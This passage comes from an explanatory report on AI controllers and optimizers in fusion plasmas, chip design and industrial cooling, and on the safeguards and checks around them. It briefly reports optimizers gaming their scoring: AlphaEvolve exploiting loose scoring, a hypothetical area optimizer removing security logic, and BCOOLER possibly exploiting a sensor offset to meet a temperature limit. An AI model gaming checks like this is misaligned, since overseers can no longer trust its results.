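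The researchers added random errors in this gap to the training. A later pulse had similar errors but stayed stable, even though its plasma was taller, which normally makes it less stable. The old plan had been best only for a machine that followed it exactly. Training had not revealed this because it had varied the physical conditions but not how well the machine carried out its commands.

For the final test, the team raised the starting current by about 20 percent, from 140 to 170 kA. They had no ramp-down data for high-performance plasmas at that current. They recorded the model's predictions of how the plasma would behave during the ramp-down beforehand, so they could not adjust them to fit the result. Both attempts ended safely, and one largely matched the predictions. The other strayed further from them because a heating beam failed and the plasma had already begun to tear, and the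 researchers considered it fortunate that it did not disrupt.

The last five high-performance pulses all ended at low current. This is encouraging, but five successes rule out only failure rates above about 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The researchers urge caution about their statistics. They also say that the learned trajectories were fairly simple, and that an expert with the same fast model might have found similar ones. If so, the main benefit came from a better way to evaluate trajectories, and people may be able to get it without accepting a strategy they can't understand.

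### DIII-D up to December 2026

Other researchers have continued to give learned controllers direct control of the coils. A conventional system at DIII-D uses magnetic measurements to reconstruct the plasma's boundary, then corrects its shape. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained networks that compute the coil commands directly from the measurements, as the TCV network had done. They could switch a network on in the middle of a pulse, so they tested it near the end, when a failure would not spoil another team's experiment.

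The team trained its first networks on plasmas that cooled down without extra heating. When one of these networks controlled a plasma with more heating than its reference case, it kept the center in place, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The team then trained new networks on a wider range of steady temperatures and densities. These kept the overall shape within about 1.5 centimeters of the target, though the vertical position of the X-point was still typically off by about 4 centimeters.

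Sensors can also fail, and neutron shielding will leave less room for them in a power plant. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) switched off a random 30 percent of the magnetic sensors in each simulated training run. They then tested the network in two pulses at DIII-D with 33 of 114 sensors disabled. The set of disabled sensors didn't change during a pulse, so the trials don't show what would happen if a sensor failed partway through.

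One of these pulses also revealed a simulation-to-hardware gap, a difference between the controller's behavior in simulation and on the real machine.

| Controller and setting | Average shape error (cm) | X-point error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, training simulator | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Learned, independent simulator | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Learned, DIII-D | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Conventional, independent simulator | 1.9 | 1.0 |

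The shape error was smaller on the real machine than in either simulator, but the X-point error was far larger. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the real sensors may have a constant offset that the conventional reconstruction corrects and the network doesn't, though they have not established this. Testing in a second simulator is a useful check, but here it did not reveal most of the X-point error. The conventional controller was also more accurate in nearly all the simulated comparisons. The learned controller's advantage is that it can work without some of its sensors, so an operator whose sensors are reliable has less reason to switch.

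Most learned controllers for tokamaks have been separate projects, each with its own safety arrangements. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describe a shared framework called PACMAN. It checks measurements for errors before passing them to the models and controllers. A controller with a faulty input sends no command, and if two controllers send conflicting commands, PACMAN passes on neither. It also keeps every command within fixed limits. The researchers have used it in nine experiments. In one, a model predicted tearing about 200 milliseconds ahead, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026).

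Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that sending no command is sometimes more dangerous than sending a bad one, and suggest that future versions could start a planned shutdown instead. Fixed minimums also carry the risk that Seo and colleagues encountered. One of the PACMAN controllers reduces this risk by accounting for hardware limits when it calculates its commands. The framework typically takes about 20 milliseconds per cycle, which is too slow to catch a plasma moving rapidly toward the top or bottom of the vessel, so faster controllers still have to do that.

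### What a power plant would need

SPARC is supposed to bring tokamaks closer to commercial use. Its main planned pulse has a current of 8.7 million amperes, about 50 times that of the final TCV test, and designers project that fusion will release about 11 times as much power as the plasma receives from outside. In late August 2026, this was still a plan. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, explained why Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), the company developing SPARC, expected it to produce net energy. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that the company raised another billion dollars that summer. The money supports its work toward a commercial power plant, according to Proctor (2026) in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*.

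SPARC and ITER will start at low performance and increase it gradually. Wang, Pau and colleagues argue that this suits their method because the model only has to predict slightly beyond its data and can learn from each step. But a small step can still be dangerous. At JET, a large tokamak in England, raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes in one type of plasma increased the share of pulses that disrupted from about 20 to about 50 percent.

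Success on a research machine is weak evidence that a controller would work in a power plant, partly because a plant needs a far lower failure rate. If each disruption closed a plant for three months and its owners could tolerate losing 5 percent of their operating time this way, they could accept about one disruption every five years. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a controller is that reliable would take about 15 years of operation without a disruption. A thousand two-second pulses at TCV would total about 33 minutes, even if every one succeeded.

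Failures on research machines also help teams improve their controllers. The TCV team learned about the gap error from a disruption, then corrected the training and tried again. The owners of a plant could not accept many disruptions. They also could not simply copy a controller that had worked elsewhere, since a plant would have fewer sensors, fewer ways to adjust the plasma and much longer pulses. Its plasma would also get much of its heat from fusion itself, unlike the plasmas at TCV and DIII-D.

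A plant does have the advantage of needing only a few kinds of plasma. Subbotin and colleagues suggest defining a narrow range of normal operation, based on the conditions a controller met in training, and treating anything outside it as a failure that triggers the machine's protection systems. This would give the controller a clear applicability domain, but the plant would need a dependable way to shut down from an abnormal state. Shutting down is itself hazardous. In JET's record-breaking high-performance campaign, most disruptions happened while operators were ending the pulse.

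## Manufactured designs: AI-found chip layouts and circuits

A plasma controller keeps making new decisions while the machine runs, but a chip design is fixed before manufacture, so engineers can spend months checking it before anyone depends on it. This checking matters because they usually can't repair a circuit once it is made and may sell millions of copies. Chipmakers developed their checks for human designs, but the checks also work on AI-proposed designs. How much the checks can establish depends on the kind of chip.

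### Sign-off

Engineers usually describe a digital circuit in a language such as Verilog. A synthesis tool turns the description into logic gates and a list of their connections. Other software places the gates on the chip and routes the wires. The design must then pass sign-off, a fixed set of checks, before it goes to the factory.

Logical equivalence checking compares the final gates with a trusted reference design and looks for any input that would make their outputs differ. Timing analysis estimates how long signals take along each path. If the clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and the slowest signal needs 1,050, that signal arrives 50 picoseconds late. Engineers must then shorten the path or slow the clock by about 5 percent. Design-rule checks make sure that wires are wide enough and far enough apart for the factory to print reliably.

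All of these checks rely on models of the factory's transistors and wires, so engineers also measure the finished chips, typically at several temperatures and voltages.

### A squaring circuit that never adds

A small example shows how an equivalence check can accept a strange circuit. Suppose a circuit must square a two-bit number, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The obvious design is a small multiplier with eight gates. An optimizer instead proposes three gates that do no addition at all. If the input bits are a (worth 2) and b (worth 1), the four output bits are:

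eights = a AND b; fours = a AND NOT b; twos = 0; ones = b

| Input (a, b) | Correct square | Output of the strange circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (0, 0) | 0 | 0000 = 0 |
| 1 (0, 1) | 1 | 0001 = 1 |
| 2 (1, 0) | 4 | 0100 = 4 |
| 3 (1, 1) | 9 | 1001 = 9 |

The outputs match for every possible input, so the check accepts the circuit, and nobody has to know why it works. (One reason is that a square always leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so the twos bit is never needed.)

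A circuit that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, far too many to try. The checker instead tries to prove that no input can make the two circuits give different outputs. If there is such an input, the checker can usually find and report it. These proofs can take too long for large multipliers, so engineers often split the proofs into smaller parts.

The proof covers only what the specification requires. Suppose the specification excludes 3 as an input. The optimizer can then remove every gate, connect a directly to the fours output and b to the ones output, and fix the other two outputs at 0. This circuit squares 0, 1 and 2 correctly, so it passes. If a later program sends it a 3, it returns 5 instead of 9.

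An equivalence check also does not cover ageing. Transistors slow down with use, and a path that barely meets its timing limit on a new chip may miss it years later. Engineers allow for this by adding a margin to the timing analysis. Security is harder to cover. Two circuits with identical outputs can draw different amounts of power, and an attacker who measures the power may be able to work out a secret key. Designers sometimes add duplicate logic to hide such differences. An optimizer scored on area might remove the duplicates, and the circuit would still pass the equivalence check because its outputs stay the same. This harm would be unscored, and finding it takes someone who knows why the extra logic was there.

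### AlphaEvolve's arithmetic circuits

Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are chips for training and running AI models, and much of their work is multiplying matrices. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) announced that the AI system of the same name had rewritten the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit used in this work. Engineers had already optimized the circuit heavily, but the system found and removed some unnecessary bits. Google required the rewrite to pass "robust verification methods" confirming that the circuit still worked correctly before integrating it into an upcoming TPU.

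AlphaEvolve exploited loose scoring in several mathematical problems, but a sound equivalence proof prevents it from doing the same with a circuit's correctness. The TPU designers could also read the change because it was written in their usual language. The hazard was therefore very small. The benefit was probably very small too, because Google's ordinary synthesis tools, which run later in the design process, independently found the same saving.

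A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In the announcement, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said it had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it directly into the silicon. The announcement gives no figures for area, speed or power, so nobody outside Google can tell how much better the circuit is. It also does not make clear whether this is a new circuit or the 2025 rewrite. If the new circuit replaced an existing one, engineers could have checked it against the old one, however odd it looked.

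*EvolVE* (2026) and *Verilog-Evolve* (2026) describe similar searches. *Verilog-Evolve* scores candidates with functional tests and rough timing estimates. Functional tests run a circuit on selected inputs, so they can miss a rare fault. The division circuit in Intel's Pentium processor had a fault that, by Intel's estimate, affected about one in nine billion random divisions. Replacing the chips cost Intel about $475 million in the mid-1990s. People designed that circuit. When an optimizer can keep trying until a design passes the tests, the design needs a final check at least as strict as a human-designed circuit does.

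### How AlphaChip arranges a chip

Engineers can use equivalence checking to establish whether a circuit is correct, but not to work out where to put its parts. A block of a modern chip may contain hundreds of macros, which are large components such as memory arrays, among hundreds of thousands or millions of small standard cells. Google's AlphaChip places the macros. A poor layout needs longer wires, which waste power and delay signals.

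Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the task to a game. The program starts with an empty grid, places one component at a time, and gets a reward based on the quality of the finished layout. It first practices on blocks from earlier chips, which is called pre-training, and then works on the new block. Routing every wire for every attempt would take far too long, so the reward depends on a quick estimate, the proxy cost. With weights that outside researchers adopted on the advice of Google engineers, it is:

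proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how crowded the components are, and congestion measures how crowded the wires are. A lower cost is better. The formula contains no timing analysis.

Moving a macro changes the length of its wires but not what they connect, so the chip still performs the same logic. Commercial software places the standard cells and routes the wires, and the finished design has to pass sign-off like any other. These steps will therefore usually reveal a bad layout before manufacture, because the block will miss its timing or be impossible to route. A layout that passes may still waste some power.

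*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the later Trillium and 7 in Axion, Google's general-purpose data center processor. The chip company MediaTek has also extended the method for its own designs. According to Goldie and colleagues, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the metrics, Google's TPU engineers took a long time to trust its layouts enough to use them, because they had to avoid unnecessary risks.

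### Is AlphaChip better than existing tools?

Google researchers introduced the method in a 2020 preprint and published it in *Nature* in 2021. In the *Nature* paper, they reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Specialists have argued ever since about this claim and the method's value, but nobody disputes that Google's chips work.

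*Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) gives the most detailed criticism of the *Nature* paper. The *Nature* paper reported results for only five TPU blocks, and Google kept the designs private, so outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment. Its six-hour figure left out pre-training on 20 other blocks. It also claimed better timing, which the program had not optimized and which varies a lot from run to run.

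Markov also doubted the method itself. AlphaChip places macros one by one, while older programs can keep moving and swapping them. AlphaChip also restricts macros to a coarse grid, which can push small ones apart. On one public test chip, the learned layout needed about 60 percent more wire than the layout from RePlAce, an academic program that treats components as electric charges repelling each other.

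Goldie and colleagues replied that the main experiments behind this criticism, published in 2023 by researchers at the University of California, San Diego, had not run AlphaChip properly. The researchers had skipped pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compared to testing a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go. On a public processor design called Ariane, AlphaChip had needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the results it achieved in 6 hours with pre-training. They added that the San Diego team had used 26 data-collecting processes instead of 512, stopped some training runs early, and tested older manufacturing technologies than Google uses.

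Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is a blind comparison from May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible ranked anonymous layouts by their final quality, and seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would happen by chance about one time in 20, and 15 to 1 about one time in 2,000. The comparison used real blocks and final results instead of the proxy cost, but outsiders can't examine the details because the designs are private and Google's software licenses forbid it to publish comparisons with the commercial products.

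Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own method, and they point out that Markov held a senior position at Synopsys, which sells competing software, and had co-written one of the critical papers he reviewed. Andrew Kahng, a leader of the San Diego team, helped create RePlAce. Markov's article repeats allegations of research misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. *Nature* investigated the paper, then removed its warning note in September 2024 and published an addendum by the authors.

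### The second round of tests

The San Diego team has since repeated its work with most of these objections in mind. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised with results up to November 2025) uses the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024. The team ran 256 data-collecting processes, allowed twice the suggested number of training rounds, and added tests based on 7-nanometer technology. On Google's own version of Ariane, the team's runs reached a better proxy cost than Google had published, which suggests that the team had set the program up correctly.

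The comparison covered three designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck, achieved a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and shorter wiring in seven. AlphaChip had better total timing in six. On the two larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of six cases. A commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest wiring of all in eight of the nine cases.

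The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor and one of the larger designs, show how misleading the proxy cost can be. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method (BlackParrot, 45-nanometer technology) | Proxy cost | Wire (meters) | Power (milliwatts) | Total lateness of signals (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.97 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 |
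| Cadence | 1.02 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 |
| RePlAce | 1.15 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 |
| Human experts | 1.26 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 |

The two methods that optimized the proxy cost scored best on it, but their layouts were the worst on every other measure. The human experts' layouts had the worst proxy score and the best timing. AlphaChip's good score was misleading, even though the program didn't tamper with anything.

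Cheng and colleagues also compared 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane that all had a low proxy cost. Their figures imply that, of two such layouts picked at random, the one with the lower proxy cost would have less wire about 70 percent of the time, but less total lateness only about 55 percent of the time, which is hardly better than chance. Goldie and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this test because it left out layouts with a high proxy cost, and they noted that weakly correlated proxies are common in machine learning. Leaving out those layouts does tend to lower the correlation, but a search chooses its final answer from among the layouts with the lowest proxy cost, so the proxy needs to be reliable among those.

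AlphaChip also needed far more computation. On BlackParrot it used about 21,500 processor-hours, by Cheng and colleagues' conversion, compared with about 900 for annealing and fewer than 3 for the Cadence program. Goldie and colleagues had complained that their method was being compared with commercial software released years later. In response, the San Diego team ran three versions of Cadence's program, the oldest from 2019, on Ariane and found little difference between them.

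Pre-training did help on an enlarged version of Ariane with 532 macros, where AlphaChip failed to learn from scratch but succeeded when it started from Google's model. Its estimated wiring was still about 14 percent longer than annealing's. On the ordinary Ariane designs, the untrained program reached a good layout about as fast as the pre-trained one, contrary to Google's experience. Training was also unstable, and identical runs on the same machine could succeed or fail.

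These results make it hard to argue that AlphaChip, as released, beats the best older methods on public designs. They are weaker evidence about Google's own use of it, because Google's engineers work on TPU blocks, which may resemble the 20 blocks used in pre-training more closely than Ariane or BlackParrot do. The engineers may also use newer versions that combine AlphaChip with a conventional placement program called DREAMPlace. Cheng and colleagues left out that combination because they wanted to test the original claims. As of November 2025, they knew of no successful published reproduction of those claims by outsiders.

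Google can use the layouts safely without settling the argument. For each block, engineers can run the full design software on a layout from AlphaChip and one from a person, then keep the better one. If AlphaChip's layout is worse, Google has wasted some computing time. The answer matters more to a smaller company deciding whether to pay for that computing time.

Research in 2026 has moved toward better scores and combined methods. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) argues that a good layout depends on many things besides wirelength, including power delivery and the space around each macro, and that programs should learn from experts' work how to score layouts. A learned score could include considerations that engineers never wrote down, but it might also penalize good layouts that look different from theirs. *See it to Place it* (2026) uses a model that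 can interpret images to guide existing placement programs. It groups the standard cells to save time during the search, then separates them for the final results, which makes the final evaluation stricter than the quick score alone.

### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Radio chips are harder to check than digital ones. Their antennas, filters and signal splitters are pieces of metal whose shape determines how electromagnetic waves move through them, and a small change in shape can have a large effect. Engineers normally start from a familiar, regular shape and adjust it through many slow simulations. Princeton University (2025) describes the work as extremely expensive and dependent on rare skills.

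Inverse design starts from the desired performance and searches for a shape that provides it. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes how Emir Ali Karahan and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras used this method in work published in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. An evolutionary algorithm varied the shapes, and a neural network predicted how each would perform, serving as a surrogate model, or fast substitute, for electromagnetic simulation. According to MathWorks, the network took in a metal pattern and the points where signals enter and leave, then predicted how the structure would pass signals between those points and how it would radiate. The search produced designs within minutes.

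The speed matters because there are so many possible patterns. A grid of only 16 by 16 squares, each with or without metal, allows about 10⁷⁷. No surrogate can learn from more than a tiny fraction of them, so some of its predictions will be wrong, and the search can pick designs that look good only because of those errors. Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the Princeton research, has acknowledged that some of the generated designs are faulty. Engineers can catch many of these by putting the best designs through a full electromagnetic simulation, which doesn't share the surrogate's errors. The simulation is slow, but they only have to run it for a few designs.

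The Princeton researchers then had chips made, including an amplifier, in an industrial 90-nanometer process. Manufacturing and measuring a design is a much stronger test than another simulation. In 2023 the group had already reported that an amplifier with inverse-designed parts could handle signals of several gigabits per second.

Reports differ somewhat on how good the newer chips are. Electronics For You reports that the generated layouts matched those of experienced engineers and in some cases outperformed them. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarizes a magazine article by Sengupta, reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Both claims could be true of different prototypes, but the more modest one is a safer guide to what another design team should expect.

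In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta said that the structures look randomly shaped. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," he said. An engineer may not know why a pattern has metal in one corner and a gap in the next but still be able to calculate accurately how it will behave, because the equations for electromagnetic waves apply to irregular shapes as well as regular ones. Understanding the pattern would still help someone modify the design or find out why a chip had failed.

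A second, independent group has reported similar success. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes power amplifiers that were designed by algorithms at the University of Southern California and are more than 30 percent efficient at the high frequencies used in car radar. The work won a best paper award at a radio chip conference in 2025. According to Wireless Design Online (2026), the earlier Princeton designs used a single layer of metal, while the new ones use several. This makes the chips smaller, and chip area costs between $5,000 and $200,000 per square millimeter. These accounts come from the university's own publicity, but the group's work at least shows that the approach isn't limited to one laboratory.

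Engineers can't check a radio chip as completely as a squaring circuit because the radio chip's inputs vary continuously. They measure it at chosen frequencies, power levels and temperatures and assume it behaves similarly in between. They could miss a narrow range where an amplifier becomes unstable, or radiation on a frequency assigned to someone else. A few good prototypes also don't show how many chips out of a million would meet the specification. Thompson's evolved circuit worked on the chip where the search took place but needed more evolution to work perfectly elsewhere. A printed metal pattern should transfer much better, because the factory aims to reproduce the same shape every time, but only measurements of many chips can confirm this.

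### Small hazard, uncertain value

An unfamiliar chip design is fairly safe to try. Engineers can reject it at any point before manufacture, and a prototype that fails on a test bench harms nobody. The remaining hazard comes from faults that sign-off and measurement both miss, which the factory would then copy into every chip. These are most likely to be security weaknesses and slow ageing, which could be serious in cars or medical devices. Human designs carry the same kinds of risk, although human designers may know of precautions that nobody included in an optimizer's score.

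The value of the new designs is harder to establish, partly because most published cases are successes. Companies announce circuits that reached production, and researchers publish prototypes that performed well. They seldom report how many candidates failed sign-off or performed worse than an ordinary design, so nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases. AlphaChip is unusual because critics built their own tests of it and published the unfavorable results.

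Results on public designs would help in evaluating AlphaChip. A reporter for Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* asked Google and DeepMind in 2024 for benchmarks showing its performance, but they provided none.

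## Deployed control policies: cooling, chemical plants and computing clusters

A learned controller in a chemical plant or data center, unlike a finished chip design, gives new commands every few minutes for years, sometimes in untested weather or equipment conditions. Several companies have been able to put such controllers into everyday use, partly because industrial plants already have protection against bad commands, which can also come from a tired operator or a faulty instrument.

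### Layers of protection

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling them, and the liquid at its base has to stay at a suitable level. Regulatory controllers do the routine work of keeping it there. The most common kind, a PID controller, compares a measurement with a target, or setpoint. It then adjusts a valve according to how large the error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. If the level still drifts too far, an alarm alerts an operator. If the operator can't correct it in time, a separate trip system shuts the column down. The levels in this example are made up:

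| Layer | When it acts | What it does | Can a learned policy override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory control | All the time | Adjusts valves to hold the level near 50% | Yes, by changing the setpoint or moving the valve itself |
| Alarm and operator | Above 70% | The operator investigates and can switch the policy off | No |
| Trip system | Above 85% | Stops the feed and the heating | No |

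Plants also have interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, mentions interlocks, emergency shutoff devices and fire protection at the chemical plant where it first tested a learned controller.

Like other runtime guards, a trip system misses some problems. A trip on high liquid level will not stop a policy that wastes steam or wears out a valve. The trip system also needs its own sensor, because a shared gauge stuck at 50 percent would give both it and the policy a false reading.

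### Google's data centers: from advice to control

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. In 2016 DeepMind announced a system that advised Google's operators on how to run this equipment. Neural networks trained on past sensor readings predicted how efficiently a data center would use electricity. Two other groups of networks predicted the data center's temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommendations would not break an operating limit.

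DeepMind said that in a live test the system reduced the energy used for cooling by 40 percent. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticized this figure for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The percentage reduction in total electricity use is much smaller. DeepMind equated the saving to a 15 percent cut in overhead, the electricity a building uses for anything other than computing. If a data center used 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, its total would fall from 112 to 110.2, or by about 1.6 percent.

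Operators reviewed every recommendation and carried out the ones they accepted. They learned some new practices this way, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But the work took too much effort, and they asked whether the system could make the changes itself.

Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, described a Google system that controlled data center cooling autonomously. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent the best ones to the data center. Google used eight safeguards. The software discarded actions when it had low confidence in its predictions. It checked the remaining actions against the operators' list of limits, and the local control system checked them again against its own. The data center stayed in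 constant contact with the cloud software and monitored the plant for breaches of its limits. If there was a breach, control passed automatically to a neutral state, with a gradual handover to avoid sudden changes. Ordinary rules were available as a backup, and operators could take over at any time.

Google also restricted the software to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. According to Gamble and Gao, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later, which they attributed to additional data. But they compared the system with the data centers' past performance, so changes in equipment or demand may also have contributed.

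The software still surprised the operators within these limits. In winter it produced colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. But an operator could understand this strategy afterwards and stop it within minutes.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a similar method at two sites outside Google: a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Trane, which provides building management systems, normally controlled the cooling at both with hand-written rules.

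The learned controller, BCOOLER, alternated daily with Trane's rules for three months at each site. The researchers discarded the first two hours after every handover because the previous controller's effects could linger. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the other building.

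This is stronger evidence than a comparison with past performance, since both controllers ran the same equipment in the same season. Engineers had also tuned Trane's rules before the trials, which made them harder to beat. But BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and the load was high, probably because equipment running near full capacity leaves the controller fewer choices. The trials took place as the weather was changing between warm and cool, so savings in midsummer might be smaller.

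BCOOLER chose a new set of commands every five minutes. It generated up to 100,000 combinations that satisfied 59 limits on the commands themselves, such as the lowest permitted water temperature. Ten neural networks then predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 limited measurements over the next 15 minutes. BCOOLER kept a combination only if, for every upper limit,

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit

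If the water must stay at or below 45°F, a combination whose ten predictions average 44.3°F with a standard deviation of 0.4 passes, because the average plus the standard deviation is 44.7°F. If another averages 44.0°F with a standard deviation of 1.5, the sum is 45.5°F and BCOOLER rejects it, although its average is lower. Among the combinations that passed, BCOOLER usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for uncertainty. In 5 percent of cases it instead tried a promising combination whose predictions were less certain, to learn more.

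This method penalizes unfamiliar commands without anyone having to estimate how wrong the predictions are, but it offers little protection if all ten networks make the same mistake.

### What went wrong in the buildings

The researchers found that their model's predictions often did not depend on the commands at all. Trane's rules had made many of the same choices day after day, so the model could predict energy use well from other readings, such as the weather and the load. The model's average error was low, but BCOOLER could not use its predictions to decide which command to choose.

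The researchers therefore tested whether the model's predictions changed correctly when one command changed and everything else stayed the same. They based the tests on relationships that cooling experts knew and past data confirmed. At one site, for instance, two chillers used more power than one at a load of around 200 tons (a unit of cooling) but less at 800 tons, so Google's lesson about spreading the load would have been wrong there at the lower load. The researchers chose models mainly by these tests, even when a model's ordinary prediction error was worse. They also trained only on data from days when BCOOLER was in control, although they had about ten times as much from days when Trane's rules were.

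The limits also caused trouble. Building managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down all their requirements. Some of the limits they supplied conflicted, so no command satisfied them all. Others were so tight that even Trane's rules violated them. The researchers and Trane relaxed several limits after finding that BCOOLER could not take actions that the rules took routinely.

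Trane's rules gave the building a safe alternative to BCOOLER. They took over if BCOOLER found no permitted command or if a measurement went too far past its limit. Staff on either side could also switch BCOOLER off, but only Trane could switch it back on.

One of BCOOLER's discoveries is harder to judge. A sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main water sensor, which was subject to a 45°F limit. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor would read 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is correct if the chiller's sensor was wrong. If the main sensor was wrong, the water was at 47°F and BCOOLER was exploiting the error. The energy savings would look the same in both cases, so someone would have to check the sensors against a third thermometer to find out which was wrong.

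### Learned cooling in 2025 and 2026

The building trials were short experiments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts them as evidence for the method in commercial cooling, but not as a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centers as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because their controller may have relied on prediction alone. Luo and colleagues, however, describe BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to Google's. Trane Technologies has since announced a different approach, a controller that plans ahead using a learned forecast of the building.

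Other companies have continued work on AI cooling. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites energy savings of 14 to 21 percent from a controller trained on past records and then run in a working data center. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reported a joint trial due to begin in July 2026. In August 2026, Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* described growing use of AI for cooling, but warned that published savings are not always comparable and may be of little use to operators in judging their own buildings. Google's 2016 figure was still the best-known benchmark.

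There is also some evidence about which safeguards work. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a controller that started by imitating existing practice and had its unsafe commands corrected before they reached the equipment. It broke temperature limits much less often than controllers that had learned only from penalties, while still saving substantial power.

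*LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated test environment for liquid-cooled supercomputers, includes a plan for introducing a controller in stages. One stage is a shadow mode, in which the controller reads live data and computes commands, but engineers only record these and compare them with the existing system's commands. This can't harm the equipment, but it doesn't show how the equipment would have responded, so a controller that passes may still behave badly once its commands affect the data it reads.

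### Four years on a distillation column

The longest record of direct AI control in the chemical industry comes from a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to JSR, whose rubber business became ENEOS Materials in 2022. Conventional controllers could not keep the liquid level in one column steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible, so operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes.

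*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura's 2026 description of the project. The company chose not to use reinforcement learning on any process that ordinary controllers already handled well. This limited what it could lose, and a process that people adjust every 15 minutes also tends to leave them time to step in.

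The controller had to pass several stages before it could move the valves:

1. It learned in a simulator of the plant.
2. Engineers checked its choices against past records, including what it would have done when problems occurred, and against live data. They sent it back for more training if its behavior was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear.
3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted.
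4. It took direct control, within fixed limits and with the plant's alarms and interlocks still active. Operators could switch it off.

The second stage would have ruled out a good strategy that nobody could explain, much as MONA does. The third gave better evidence than a shadow mode, because the accepted recommendations affected the column. It did not show what the recommendations that operators rejected would have done.

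Yokogawa says that it built the controller and that JSR assessed whether the controller was safe and valid. The companies also planned how to respond if the controller malfunctioned.

The controller ran the column continuously for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. No operator had to take over, and all the product met its specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after nearly a year of testing, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. The same model kept working after maintenance crews modified the plant.

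Yokogawa says the controller reduced steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40 percent compared with manual control. The figure refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not to the whole plant's consumption. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes the controller as a normal part of operations, and Sakura said in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. Sakura also said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier."

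### A gas plant and a simulated reactor

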